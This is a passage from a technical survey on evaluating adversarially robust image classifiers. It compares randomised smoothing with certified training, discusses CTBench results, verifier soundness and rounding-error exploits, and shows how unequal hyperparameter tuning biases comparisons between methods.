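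The formula also requires the same σ for the original image and every altered version of it. Some researchers choose σ separately for each image, which raises the scores. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) tested one noise-trained CIFAR-10 network both ways. Its average certified radius was 0.494 with fixed noise and 0.821 with noise chosen for each image. But if the altered image would get a different σ, a different vote decides its label, and the formula no longer applies. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs an example where such a method reports a wrong radius. Scores from per-image noise therefore need their own proof before anyone compares them with fixed-noise scores.

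### What a certified score leaves out

Two papers can both report "certified accuracy" and mean quite different things.

| | IBP and CROWN | Branch and bound | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain | Certain | Wrong with probability at most α per image |
| Usual norm | ℓ∞; CROWN also handles ℓ1 and ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Cost of one prediction | One run of the network | One run | 100 runs or more |
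| Cost of one certificate | About two runs for IBP, more for CROWN | Anything up to the time limit | About 100,000 runs |
| What raises the score without retraining | A tighter bound | More time or faster hardware | More samples |

The choice of verifier affects comparisons even among methods whose guarantees hold with certainty. Mao and colleagues complain that papers on certified training often copy rivals' scores from earlier publications that used different verifiers and time limits. A new method can then lead only because it was evaluated with a better verifier. Running the same weak verifier on every network isn't fair either. Gowal and colleagues point out that training against one type of bound can make a network easy to verify with that bound and hard to verify with others, so they used an exact solver on all the networks in their comparison.

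With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, smoothing can be expected to produce up to ten wrong certificates. That is a tenth of a percentage point, too small to change most rankings. Cohen and colleagues call the result approximate certified accuracy and consider the difference negligible. The errors may matter more to someone who needs a guarantee for one particular decision.

The difference in norms matters more. An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate with a much smaller radius, because changing all d colour values by ε makes an ℓ2 change of ε√d. The radius of 1.16 from the example covers ℓ∞ changes of just over 5 levels on a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one level on a 224 × 224 ImageNet one. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate for 8 levels guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.03. A smoothed classifier and an IBP-trained network can therefore each look very weak when measured in the other's norm.

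The methods also differ in how much computation they need at the time of use. A network with certified training needs a single run per prediction, and its developers can do the verification in advance on test images. A smoothed classifier needs many runs per prediction. On the hardware Cohen and colleagues used in 2019, an ImageNet prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds and a certificate took 110 seconds. Anyone who needs a certificate for each new image, and not just a score on a test set, has to repeat the longer computation every time.

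### Average certified radius

Smoothing gives each image its own radius, so many papers summarise a model by the average certified radius (ACR). An image that the model gets wrong or abstains on counts as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR.

Their first argument concerns a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer. Noise never changes that answer, so p is exactly 1, and only the number of samples limits the radius. On a test set with two equally common classes, this classifier gets half the images wrong, but its ACR grows without limit as the samples increase. Sun and colleagues compare it with a useful classifier that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the lead changes twice:

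| Samples | ACR, constant answer | ACR, 90% of votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead for good. The useful one can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28.

The same property of the formula affects serious classifiers, not only constant ones. Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1, so easy images dominate the average. With 100,000 samples, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an image whose answer was already safe adds as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another, which turns a wrong answer into a correct one. Raising p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

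Sun and colleagues tested whether a method could do well by exploiting this. They started from ordinary training on noisy images and made three changes: they dropped the hard images partway through training, showed the network the easy images more often, and searched for the noise most likely to cause errors on the easy images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the ACR rose from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above the 0.757 of the best earlier method. Clean accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. On ImageNet, the same recipe achieved between 85% and 97% of the best published methods' gain in ACR over ordinary noise training.

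The published methods show a milder form of the same pattern. They classify fewer hard images correctly and certify larger radii on easy ones. Their developers used ACR to decide which ideas worked, though most of the methods were not designed to neglect hard images. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024 that modified the base classifier and claimed the best results to date. Seven based that claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

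The gains at large radii are still real. At a radius of 1.75, the network trained mainly on easy images certified 23.0% of the test set, compared with 4.8% for ordinary noise training. But a single average doesn't show where the gain came from or what was lost to get it. When every model gets the same number of samples and the same α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, with the best σ for that radius. When those settings vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test images, measured with many samples. If two models use the same σ and, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, the first has at least as many images with p above the threshold as the second, then the first is at least as good for any number of samples.

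Which method certifies more images can depend on the perturbation budget, as it can for accuracy under attack. In the σ = 0.5 comparison, ordinary noise training certifies more images at radii of 0 and 0.25, but the network trained on easy images certifies more at radii of 0.5 and above.

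## Why certified and attacked accuracy disagree

The best published attacked accuracies are usually well above the best certified ones. Part of the difference comes from images that the attacks fail to break and the verifier fails to certify on the same network. The rest comes from differences between networks, because developers train some for accuracy under attack and others to be easy to certify, and the easily certified ones tend to make more mistakes. A better verifier would shrink the difference within a network, but it could not correct those mistakes.

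Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network by several methods, so their results show how large each part is. The table gives percentages of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. "Broken" images are those the network classified correctly until an attack succeeded. "Undecided" images survived the attacks but have no proof of robustness. EDAC is a newer variant of adversarial training.

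| Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27 | – | – | – | – |
| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 16.26 | about 72 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | about 0 | 16.76 | about 72 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 11.39 | 0.11 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 12.30 | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 11.13 | 3.28 |

Attacked and certified accuracy differ by about 72 points for the PGD-trained network. Its certified accuracy is zero because the verifier timed out on the ten images tested, so nobody knows how many of the images in that gap are truly safe. For the IBP network, the gap is 0.11 points, or 11 images, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly.

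Comparing the PGD network's attacked accuracy with MTL-IBP's certified accuracy gives a gap of 8 points, which mixes the two effects:

$$72.41 - 64.41 = (72.41 - 67.69) + (67.69 - 64.41) = 4.72 + 3.28$$

The 3.28 points come from undecided MTL-IBP images, which were neither successfully attacked nor certified. The 4.72 points are the difference between the two networks' accuracy under attack. Most of that difference is probably a real loss of robustness, since AutoAttack is a strong test of ordinary adversarially trained networks. The real loss could be as large as 8 points if all the undecided images are vulnerable. For IBP, the corresponding gap is 16.42 points, of which 16.31 are a difference in accuracy under attack and 0.11 come from undecided images.

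The loss of clean accuracy doesn't have this uncertainty, because it can be measured without attacks or proofs. Compared with standard training, clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower with PGD training, 12.5 with MTL-IBP and 23.8 with IBP.

### Where proofs go missing

Loose bounds are the easiest cause to demonstrate, because an evaluator can run several verifiers on one network. Mao and colleagues did this at the same budget with interval bounds, the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds, and MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. The figures are certified accuracies in percent, and attacked accuracy is their upper limit.

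| Training | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Switching the verifier from interval bounds to MN-BaB raises the certified accuracy of the same MTL-IBP network by almost 64 points. The switch also reverses the ranking with interval bounds, where IBP training appears far better than MTL-IBP.

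At this budget, Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, and the two disagreed on only 15 of the 10,000 images. That agreement is weak evidence that the remaining images are vulnerable, since both programs work on the same principles and may fail on the same hard cases.

The difficulty of verifying a case depends largely on the number of unstable units, which are ReLUs that can switch between zero and a positive output within the perturbation budget. Each one may add linear regions around the image, which a branch-and-bound verifier may have to examine separately.

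Mao and colleagues estimated the number of such units by feeding each network 50 noisy copies of an image and recording which units switched. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network. Adversarial training reduces the number compared with standard training, and certified training reduces it further. Many regions can also widen the gap by fragmenting the loss, which makes it harder for a gradient attack to find the worst input. Attacked accuracy may then be too high on the same images whose robustness the verifier cannot decide.

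On CIFAR-10, between 0.97% and 1.26% of the IBP network's units could switch. The lower limit comes from sampling and the upper limit from interval bounds. For the MTL-IBP network, the range was 1.53% to 3.42%. Interval bounds therefore leave more of its units unresolved, which helps explain why MTL-IBP networks need a stronger verifier.

This difficulty lowers certified accuracy because images that time out count as uncertified. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, certifying the MTL-IBP network took about 75 hours on one graphics card. The zero for PGD training is partly due to the network's size, as smaller adversarially trained networks are easier to verify. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite competition results in which verifiers, given up to five minutes per instance, reached an answer on up to 80% of instances for a small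 adversarially trained network. Some of those answers may have been counterexamples, so 80% is not a certified accuracy.

### Why networks that are easy to certify make more mistakes

Certified training narrows a network's bounds by constraining its weights, which also weakens the network's response to real differences between images. To measure this constraint, Mao and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a local linear approximation, then divided the width of the best possible output interval by the width of the interval IBP computes. A ratio near 1 means training has forced the weights into a form for which IBP's intervals are nearly exact. At the smaller perturbation budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower ratios always had higher certified accuracy, and the best had ratios close to 0. At the larger budgets the pattern was much less clear, and networks with similar ratios could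 differ considerably in certified accuracy. Relaxing the constraint therefore helps only while the verifier can still certify the resulting network.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues investigated what makes the loss in accuracy larger or smaller in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023). They compared adversarial training with four certified methods and attacked all the networks with an extended version of AutoAttack, so the comparison did not depend on whether robustness could be proved. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method trailed adversarial training by up to 25 points in clean accuracy and up to 15 points under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points.

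They then varied three properties of the task. Much of this work used artificial data, where the network had to tell which of two spheres with the same centre a point lay on. They compared adversarial training with COAP, a certified method based on linear bounds.

- **Budget.** A larger perturbation budget widened the gap in both clean and robust accuracy, on the spheres and on CIFAR-10.
- **Distance between classes.** Moving the spheres closer together widened the gap to as much as 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 in robust accuracy.
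- **Direction of the allowed changes.** The attacker could move an input only along a few random directions at right angles to each other. Adding directions, with the budget unchanged, made it more likely that one pointed towards the other class. On the spheres, this widened the gap to as much as 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the maximum gaps were 15 and 5.

The experiment on directions is particularly useful because checking a few straight lines is easy. De Bartolomeis and colleagues could therefore measure robust accuracy exactly, without relying on an attack that might miss adversarial examples, so the gap they found there is a real loss.

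De Bartolomeis and colleagues argue that all three changes require a more complicated boundary between the classes. The network needs more linear pieces to represent it, so more units can switch near each training example, and the computed bounds become looser. The region that training treats as reachable may then extend into the other class, and the loss penalises the network for errors that no allowed input could cause. In the experiments, the number of switching units rose with each of the three changes. But the researchers could not vary that number while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

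They also found an exception to the rule that looser bounds train better networks. Under ℓ2 budgets, and under small ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, COAP did better than the interval methods even though its bounds are tighter.

Another of their exceptions has held up less well. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, their best certified method beat adversarial training under attack. In the CTBench results at the same budget, adversarial training with PGD leads with 98.97%, and the best certified method has 98.58%. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) criticise the earlier study in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* for using different schedules and optimisers for different methods, and for a weak adversarial baseline on MNIST.

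The 2023 experiments also did not include SABR or MTL-IBP, which constrain the weights less. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP has an attacked accuracy 11.6 points higher than IBP, closing about 70% of the gap between IBP and PGD training. Much of the measured loss therefore came from particular training methods.

### Reversals at larger budgets

At a budget of 8/255, some networks with certified training appear to beat PGD training even under attack. These are CTBench's figures for CIFAR-10, in percent:

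| Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| EDAC | 78.95 | 42.48 | about 0 |
| IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

SABR scores 0.18 points, or 18 images, higher than PGD training and more than six points lower than EDAC. Its clean accuracy is 26 points lower than that of either method.

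Mao and colleagues also attacked the two groups of networks differently, which complicates the comparison. They used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, but combined PGD with MN-BaB's search for counterexamples on the networks with certified training. They say the two attacks are similarly strong in practice, and that the MN-BaB combination is slightly stronger on networks with certified training because its search is complete. If that is right, the choice of attacks put SABR at a disadvantage and cannot explain its lead.

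The certificates support part of this defence. Since MN-BaB proved 35.34% of the images safe for SABR, no attack could lower SABR's 36.11% by more than 0.77 points. The PGD figure has no such limit, and MN-BaB's search might have lowered it. But 0.77 points is over four times SABR's lead, so the data are not enough to establish which network is more robust. A fairer test would run both tools on every network and count each image by its worst result.

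CTBench's PGD baseline was also weaker than it could have been. De Palma and colleagues trained the same architecture with N-FGSM, a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses one noisy attack step, and reached 37.76% under AutoAttack, more than either PGD or SABR in CTBench. Their own PGD baseline, with ten steps, reached 40.14%. They suggest regularisation as a likely reason, since they used weight decay, the usual choice in adversarial training, while CTBench penalised the absolute size of the weights.

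In a few cases, certificates prove that a network from certified training is more robust than one trained against attacks. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, CTBench's PGD network kept 93.83% accuracy under attack. TAPS, which uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, reached 93.95% certified accuracy. Attacked accuracy is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the TAPS network is certainly the more robust of the two on these test images. The lead is only 12 images, though, and another run of TAPS could lose it. EDAC kept 95.02% under attack, more than any of the certified methods.

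### Certified training aimed at attacked accuracy

Developers normally tune certified training for certified accuracy, so its results under attack may understate the accuracy it can reach there. De Palma and colleagues tuned it for accuracy under attack instead. They were especially interested in catastrophic overfitting, a failure of low-compute adversarial training. A network trained against one-step attacks can suddenly learn to resist only those attacks, and its accuracy under multi-step attacks then falls to almost zero.

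They found that adding interval bounds to the loss could prevent the collapse. Their most reliable version across the settings they tested, Exp-IBP, multiplies the attack loss and the interval loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{Exp}} = L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;L_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Multiplying the attack and interval losses instead of adding them matters in deep networks, where interval bounds become extremely large. At the start of training, with a budget of 24/255, the average interval loss was about 10⁴ for a five-layer network, 10⁶ for a seven-layer one and 2 × 10¹⁶ for an 18-layer residual network. If the attack loss were 0.4 and α were 0.1, the weighted sum in MTL-IBP would be about 2 × 10¹⁵ for the deepest network, so the attack loss would have no noticeable effect. The product in Exp-IBP would be about 19.

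De Palma and colleagues trained the seven-layer network on a long schedule and obtained these average accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. PGD-10 and PGD-5 denote adversarial training with ten and five attack steps.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 |
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 |
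| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 |

At 8/255, Exp-IBP had slightly higher accuracy under attack than N-FGSM, the attack it builds on, and higher accuracy than PGD-5. It weighted the interval loss at only 0.005 for this budget, and interval bounds could not certify a single image. The best published networks from this family, tuned for certificates, reached 36.50% under attack. Tuning for accuracy under attack instead gained about two points on that measure but lost the certificates that interval bounds can easily compute.

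At 24/255, plain IBP training did best. Interval bounds alone certified an average of 16.56% of the images, more than the 15.14% that the PGD-10 networks still classified correctly under attack. The advantage is therefore real, but the IBP networks are poor classifiers, with a clean accuracy of 23.5% on a ten-class task, compared with 40.0% for PGD-10.

The benefit of certified training also depends on the data and the network. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, IBP had 3.78% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.15% for PGD-10. On the 18-layer network, with a shorter schedule, Exp-IBP remained behind PGD-10 even on CIFAR-10. Certified training can thus improve attacked accuracy on small networks, easy datasets and large perturbation budgets, but these experiments give no reason to prefer it elsewhere.

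### When certified accuracy is above attacked accuracy

One network's certified accuracy may legitimately exceed another's attacked accuracy, as it does for TAPS and PGD on MNIST. For a single network, however, it would mean that some image has both a proof of safety and a successful attack. A table with such a result contains one of three errors:

- A bug. The verifier may accept a false proof, or the attack may return images outside the budget.
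- Different threat models. Many networks first rescale their inputs, for example by dividing colour values by their standard deviation, which is about a quarter of the full range on CIFAR-10. If the verifier applies the budget after this step and the attack applies it before, the proof covers changes only about a quarter as large.
- Different test images. If the attack ran on all 10,000 images and the verifier on 1,000 of them, sampling error alone could move certified accuracy by about three points.

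Attacks and a verifier can contradict each other on individual images even when their average accuracies look consistent. Suppose attacks break 40 of 100 images and a verifier certifies 45. An attacked accuracy of 60% and a certified accuracy of 45% look consistent, but if three images are both broken and certified, at least three of the results are wrong. Evaluators should therefore compare the results image by image.

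Even that check exposes a false proof only when an attack finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no competitor found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In response, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with planted counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*.

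To build a benchmark for verifiers, researchers chose a random altered version of an input and trained a network to misclassify it by a small margin, because a large margin would make the counterexample easy to find. At the same time, they trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else. They then kept only the planted counterexamples that a stronger attack failed to find. The resulting 26 networks, with 206 hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on the CROWN bounds. The 2025 verification competition included a version of the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that every instance in that version has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

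### Rounding errors

A verifier without bugs can still issue a false certificate, because it usually analyses the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while real computers round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to construct adversarial images that exploit this difference, with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports success rates for a similar attack. In the weaker of its two threat models, the attack succeeded in more than 50% of trials with random linear classifiers, up to 23% with a linear classifier for MNIST and up to 15% with a neural network.

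These rates are probably much higher than the error in a typical certified accuracy. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) explains why for certificates that use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a margin can change as the input moves. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 3, the margin can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance, and the budget is 0.2. The margin can then fall by at most 2, leaving at least 1. The certificate would be false only if the rounding errors in the margins of the original and altered images together exceeded that 1 plus the amount by which the bound overestimates the fall.

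In ordinary networks that use 32-bit numbers, rounding errors are tiny and most certified images have more than enough margin to absorb them. The 2022 attack instead targeted classifiers that report a certified radius for each input. When that radius is as large as the proof permits, there is almost no margin for rounding error at its edge.

Rounding is a more serious problem when the attacker supplies the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. A computer that uses the usual 64-bit numbers and works from left to right gets 0, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. A computer that does the subtraction first gets 1. An attacker can use such differences to build a network that detects which kind of machine it is running on. Szász and colleagues built networks that behaved normally in exact arithmetic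 and maliciously in a chosen environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the malicious behaviour.

Computing the proof more precisely would not solve this, because the proof would still describe a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error, as a possible solution. Rounding is unlikely to change the ranking in a comparison of networks that researchers trained honestly, but it is a greater concern for a buyer who receives a network and its certificate from a stranger.

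### Are ℓp certificates worth their cost?

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, training with MTL-IBP instead of PGD lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points and accuracy under attack by about five, but it provides proofs of robustness for 64% of the test images. Researchers disagree about how valuable those proofs are.

Mangal and colleagues defend certificates mainly because they remain valid against attacks that nobody has invented yet. They accept that small ℓp changes are a narrow threat, but consider resistance to them a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. However, they think certification is useful mainly when training prepares the network for it, because verifying other networks is too slow.

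The most obvious objection is that attackers can leave the certified region. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 doesn't cover an image in which one colour value has changed by 3 levels, though nobody could see the difference. It also doesn't cover a small rotation, which alters many pixels by large amounts. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users who hear the word "guarantee" may not realise it has these limits.

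Mangal and colleagues reply that ℓp methods can be extended to some of these changes. For a rotation, a verifier can treat the angle as the input and bound it instead of the pixels. They also argue that no formal definition covers every change that preserves a picture's meaning. A second network could check whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. The reply is convincing for rotations and other changes that a few numbers describe. However, a user still needs a separate certificate for each type of change, and a high ℓp score does not replace those certificates.

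Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate proves only that a model gives the same answer for nearby inputs, and that answer may be wrong. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would get a certificate for every picture. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, so a certificate for a new input does not show that the input is genuine.

This is only a weak objection to comparing learners by certified accuracy. The evaluator knows the correct labels and counts only correct answers, so the constant classifier scores no higher than its clean accuracy. The objection matters more in deployment, where nobody knows the correct label in advance.

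A certificate still rules out some attacks. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most ε, and the model certifies its answer on the altered image out to a radius of ε. The original image lies within that radius, so the model must give it the same answer. The attack therefore did not change the answer, although that answer may have been wrong from the start. To turn a correct answer into a wrong but certified one, the attacker must move the image further than the certified radius. The disagreement is thus about whether a limit on the attacker's changes is realistic, which depends on the application.

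Certificates can also help attackers. If a model publishes a certified radius with each answer, an attacker knows that no attack inside that radius will work and can start searching beyond it. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. Their broader fear is "security theater", in which a company might rely on a certificate and neglect other protections. They argue that overconfidence could cancel the benefit of having partial protection rather than none. This is a prediction about how people behave, and they call for research on it but offer no measurements. Clearly stating the norm, the budget and the share of inputs covered would take little effort and address part of the problem.

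The two sides might weigh these benefits differently if certification reduced accuracy less. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable. If inputs with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate, robust within ε and easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound. The result does not show that any training method can find this classifier from a limited set of examples. The best certified accuracy in CTBench on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is only 35.41%, so current methods are still far from it.

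## Tuning and model selection

Two teams trained the same architecture with PGD on CIFAR-10, and the network from De Palma and colleagues was four percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than the one from Mao and colleagues. The teams had chosen different hyperparameters, which are the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the strength of regularisation. A four-point difference can put a new method ahead of an old one, so a fair comparison has to control for the effort spent tuning each method.

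### How unequal tuning creates a winner

Comparisons usually become unfair without any dishonesty. A team tunes its new method, reports its best run, and copies the baseline's score from its original paper. Copying saves computation, and the baseline's developers seem best placed to tune it, but they may have tuned it for a different network, a shorter training schedule or a weaker verifier. According to Mao and colleagues, published scores in certified training are also the best of three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

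Suppose two methods, A and B, are equally good. With either method, the accuracy of a run under attack varies around 50% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A team invents A and trains it 50 times with different settings, but trains B only once. Each of the 51 runs is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability 50/51, or 98%. The average size of its false lead depends on the number of tries:

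| Tries for A | Expected best score | Expected lead over one run of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 52.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 52.5 | 2.5 |

Ten tries already produce about two thirds of the lead that 50 do, so even a modest search biases the result.

What A's lead means depends on why the runs differ. If the settings cause the variation, A's best network is better than B's, but B would have done as well with 50 tries. If the seed causes it, the network is as good as it looks, but anyone who retrains it with the same settings and a new seed will on average lose the gain. If the runs differ only by luck on the test images, the lead disappears on new images. Giving B 50 tries makes the comparison fair in every case, while scoring the chosen networks on new images removes only the luck with the test images.

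### Adversarial training in 2020

Two studies from 2020 showed how much this had affected adversarial training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tabulated the settings behind 21 implementations on CIFAR-10. The length of training ranged from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the data), and the batch size from 32 to 256 images. The implementations also used three different values of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Pang and colleagues then trained one wide network with PGD at each of those values and got these accuracies, in percent, at 8/255:

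| Weight decay | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest adds more than seven points of accuracy under PGD and almost six under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy changes by less than 0.3 points. A team that checked its settings only on clean images would miss this gain. Networks with standard training are also insensitive to weight decay, so experience with them is a poor guide to tuning robust ones.

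The same study makes it possible to see what unequal settings do to a contest between two methods. With the same architecture and budget, TRADES reached 50.94% under AutoAttack with a weight decay of 0.0002 and 53.83% with 0.0005. Its lead over PGD training, in points, was therefore:

| | TRADES at 0.0002 | TRADES at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 0.0002 | +2.22 | +5.11 |
| PGD training at 0.0005 | −1.25 | +1.64 |

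When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads the baseline by about two points. Tuning only TRADES more than doubles that lead, while tuning only the baseline puts the baseline ahead.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the length of training had an equally large effect. Researchers usually train standard networks for as long as they can, since this rarely lowers accuracy on test images. When Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under a 10-step attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training. It fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack fell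 from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch at which it did best. The TRADES code already did a form of this by ending training one epoch after the learning rate dropped, whereas Mądry and colleagues had trained to the end. Rice and colleagues applied early stopping to PGD training and tested both networks with the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under attack, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on PGD training. None of the regularisation and data augmentation methods they tried did better than early stopping alone. The one clear gain came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra training images, which raised a smaller network's accuracy under attack from about 53% to 59.8%.

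That comparison was also unequal, because Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and the TRADES network used 0.0002. Pang and colleagues attribute part of the strong PGD result to such settings. TRADES keeps a small lead when both methods use the same weight decay and stop early, so the 2020 results show that its published advantage came partly from a modestly better loss function and partly from a better stopping rule.

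### Retuning certified training

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues put the competing certified training methods into one program, tuned each one, and certified every network with the same verifier and time limit. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods. After retuning, IBP reached 93.80% and the best newer method, TAPS, reached 93.95%.

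Mao and colleagues express the advantage as a relative difference in certified error, the share of images without a certificate. IBP's published error of 6.90% was 8.15% larger than its rivals' 6.38%. After retuning, IBP's error was 6.20%, which is 2.48% larger than its rivals' 6.05%. In absolute terms, the rivals' lead fell from 52 test images to 15. Averaged over three seeds, the lead after retuning is only about eight images, less than the variation between seeds.

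Some advantages remained after retuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer method, MTL-IBP, led IBP by 10.4 points of certified accuracy in the published results and by 8.4 points after retuning.

Part of the improvement came from repairing code. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using the mean and spread of that output over the current batch of images. Mao and colleagues found two faults in how published programs handled it:

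- Some programs split a batch into parts to fit it into memory and added up the gradients, but normalised each part with its own statistics. These are noisier than the statistics of the full batch.
- Some changed the statistics in the middle of a training step, using running averages for the attack and current values for the clean loss. The two losses then belonged to slightly different networks, so combining them made no sense.

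CTBench uses one set of full-batch statistics throughout, which allowed Mao and colleagues to mix some clean loss into the training. At small budgets, this raised both clean and certified accuracy by a large margin. A team that retuned the old programs without fixing them could not have found those settings.

The repair also makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from tuning. In the one case where Mao and colleagues could separate the two, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published settings gave 93.18% in the new program and tuning raised that to 93.80%, so tuning accounts for nearly all of the gain. IBP's result changed much more on a smaller, five-layer network, where they compared CTBench with the program of De Palma and colleagues, using settings tuned for the seven-layer network. In the older program, IBP certified 81.81% of the images, about ten points less than MTL-IBP's 91.45%. In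 CTBench, with both the code and the settings changed, IBP certified 92.88%, slightly more than MTL-IBP's 92.49%.

### Why one configuration misleads

Mao and colleagues chose settings for certified accuracy and treated gains in clean accuracy as a bonus. De Palma and colleagues had maximised the sum of the two. Kaulen and colleagues report that most papers on certified training don't state what they optimised. The choice can change which method ranks first. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks had 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, while an MTL-IBP network of theirs had 79.87% and 64.54%. MTL-IBP is ahead by 0.43 points on certified accuracy alone, but SABR is ahead by 1.66 points on the sum.

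Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole Pareto fronts. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the front consists of the configurations that no other configuration dominates. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already proposed tuning adversarial training for several objectives at once, on the grounds that settings that work for one dataset or network generally fail on others.

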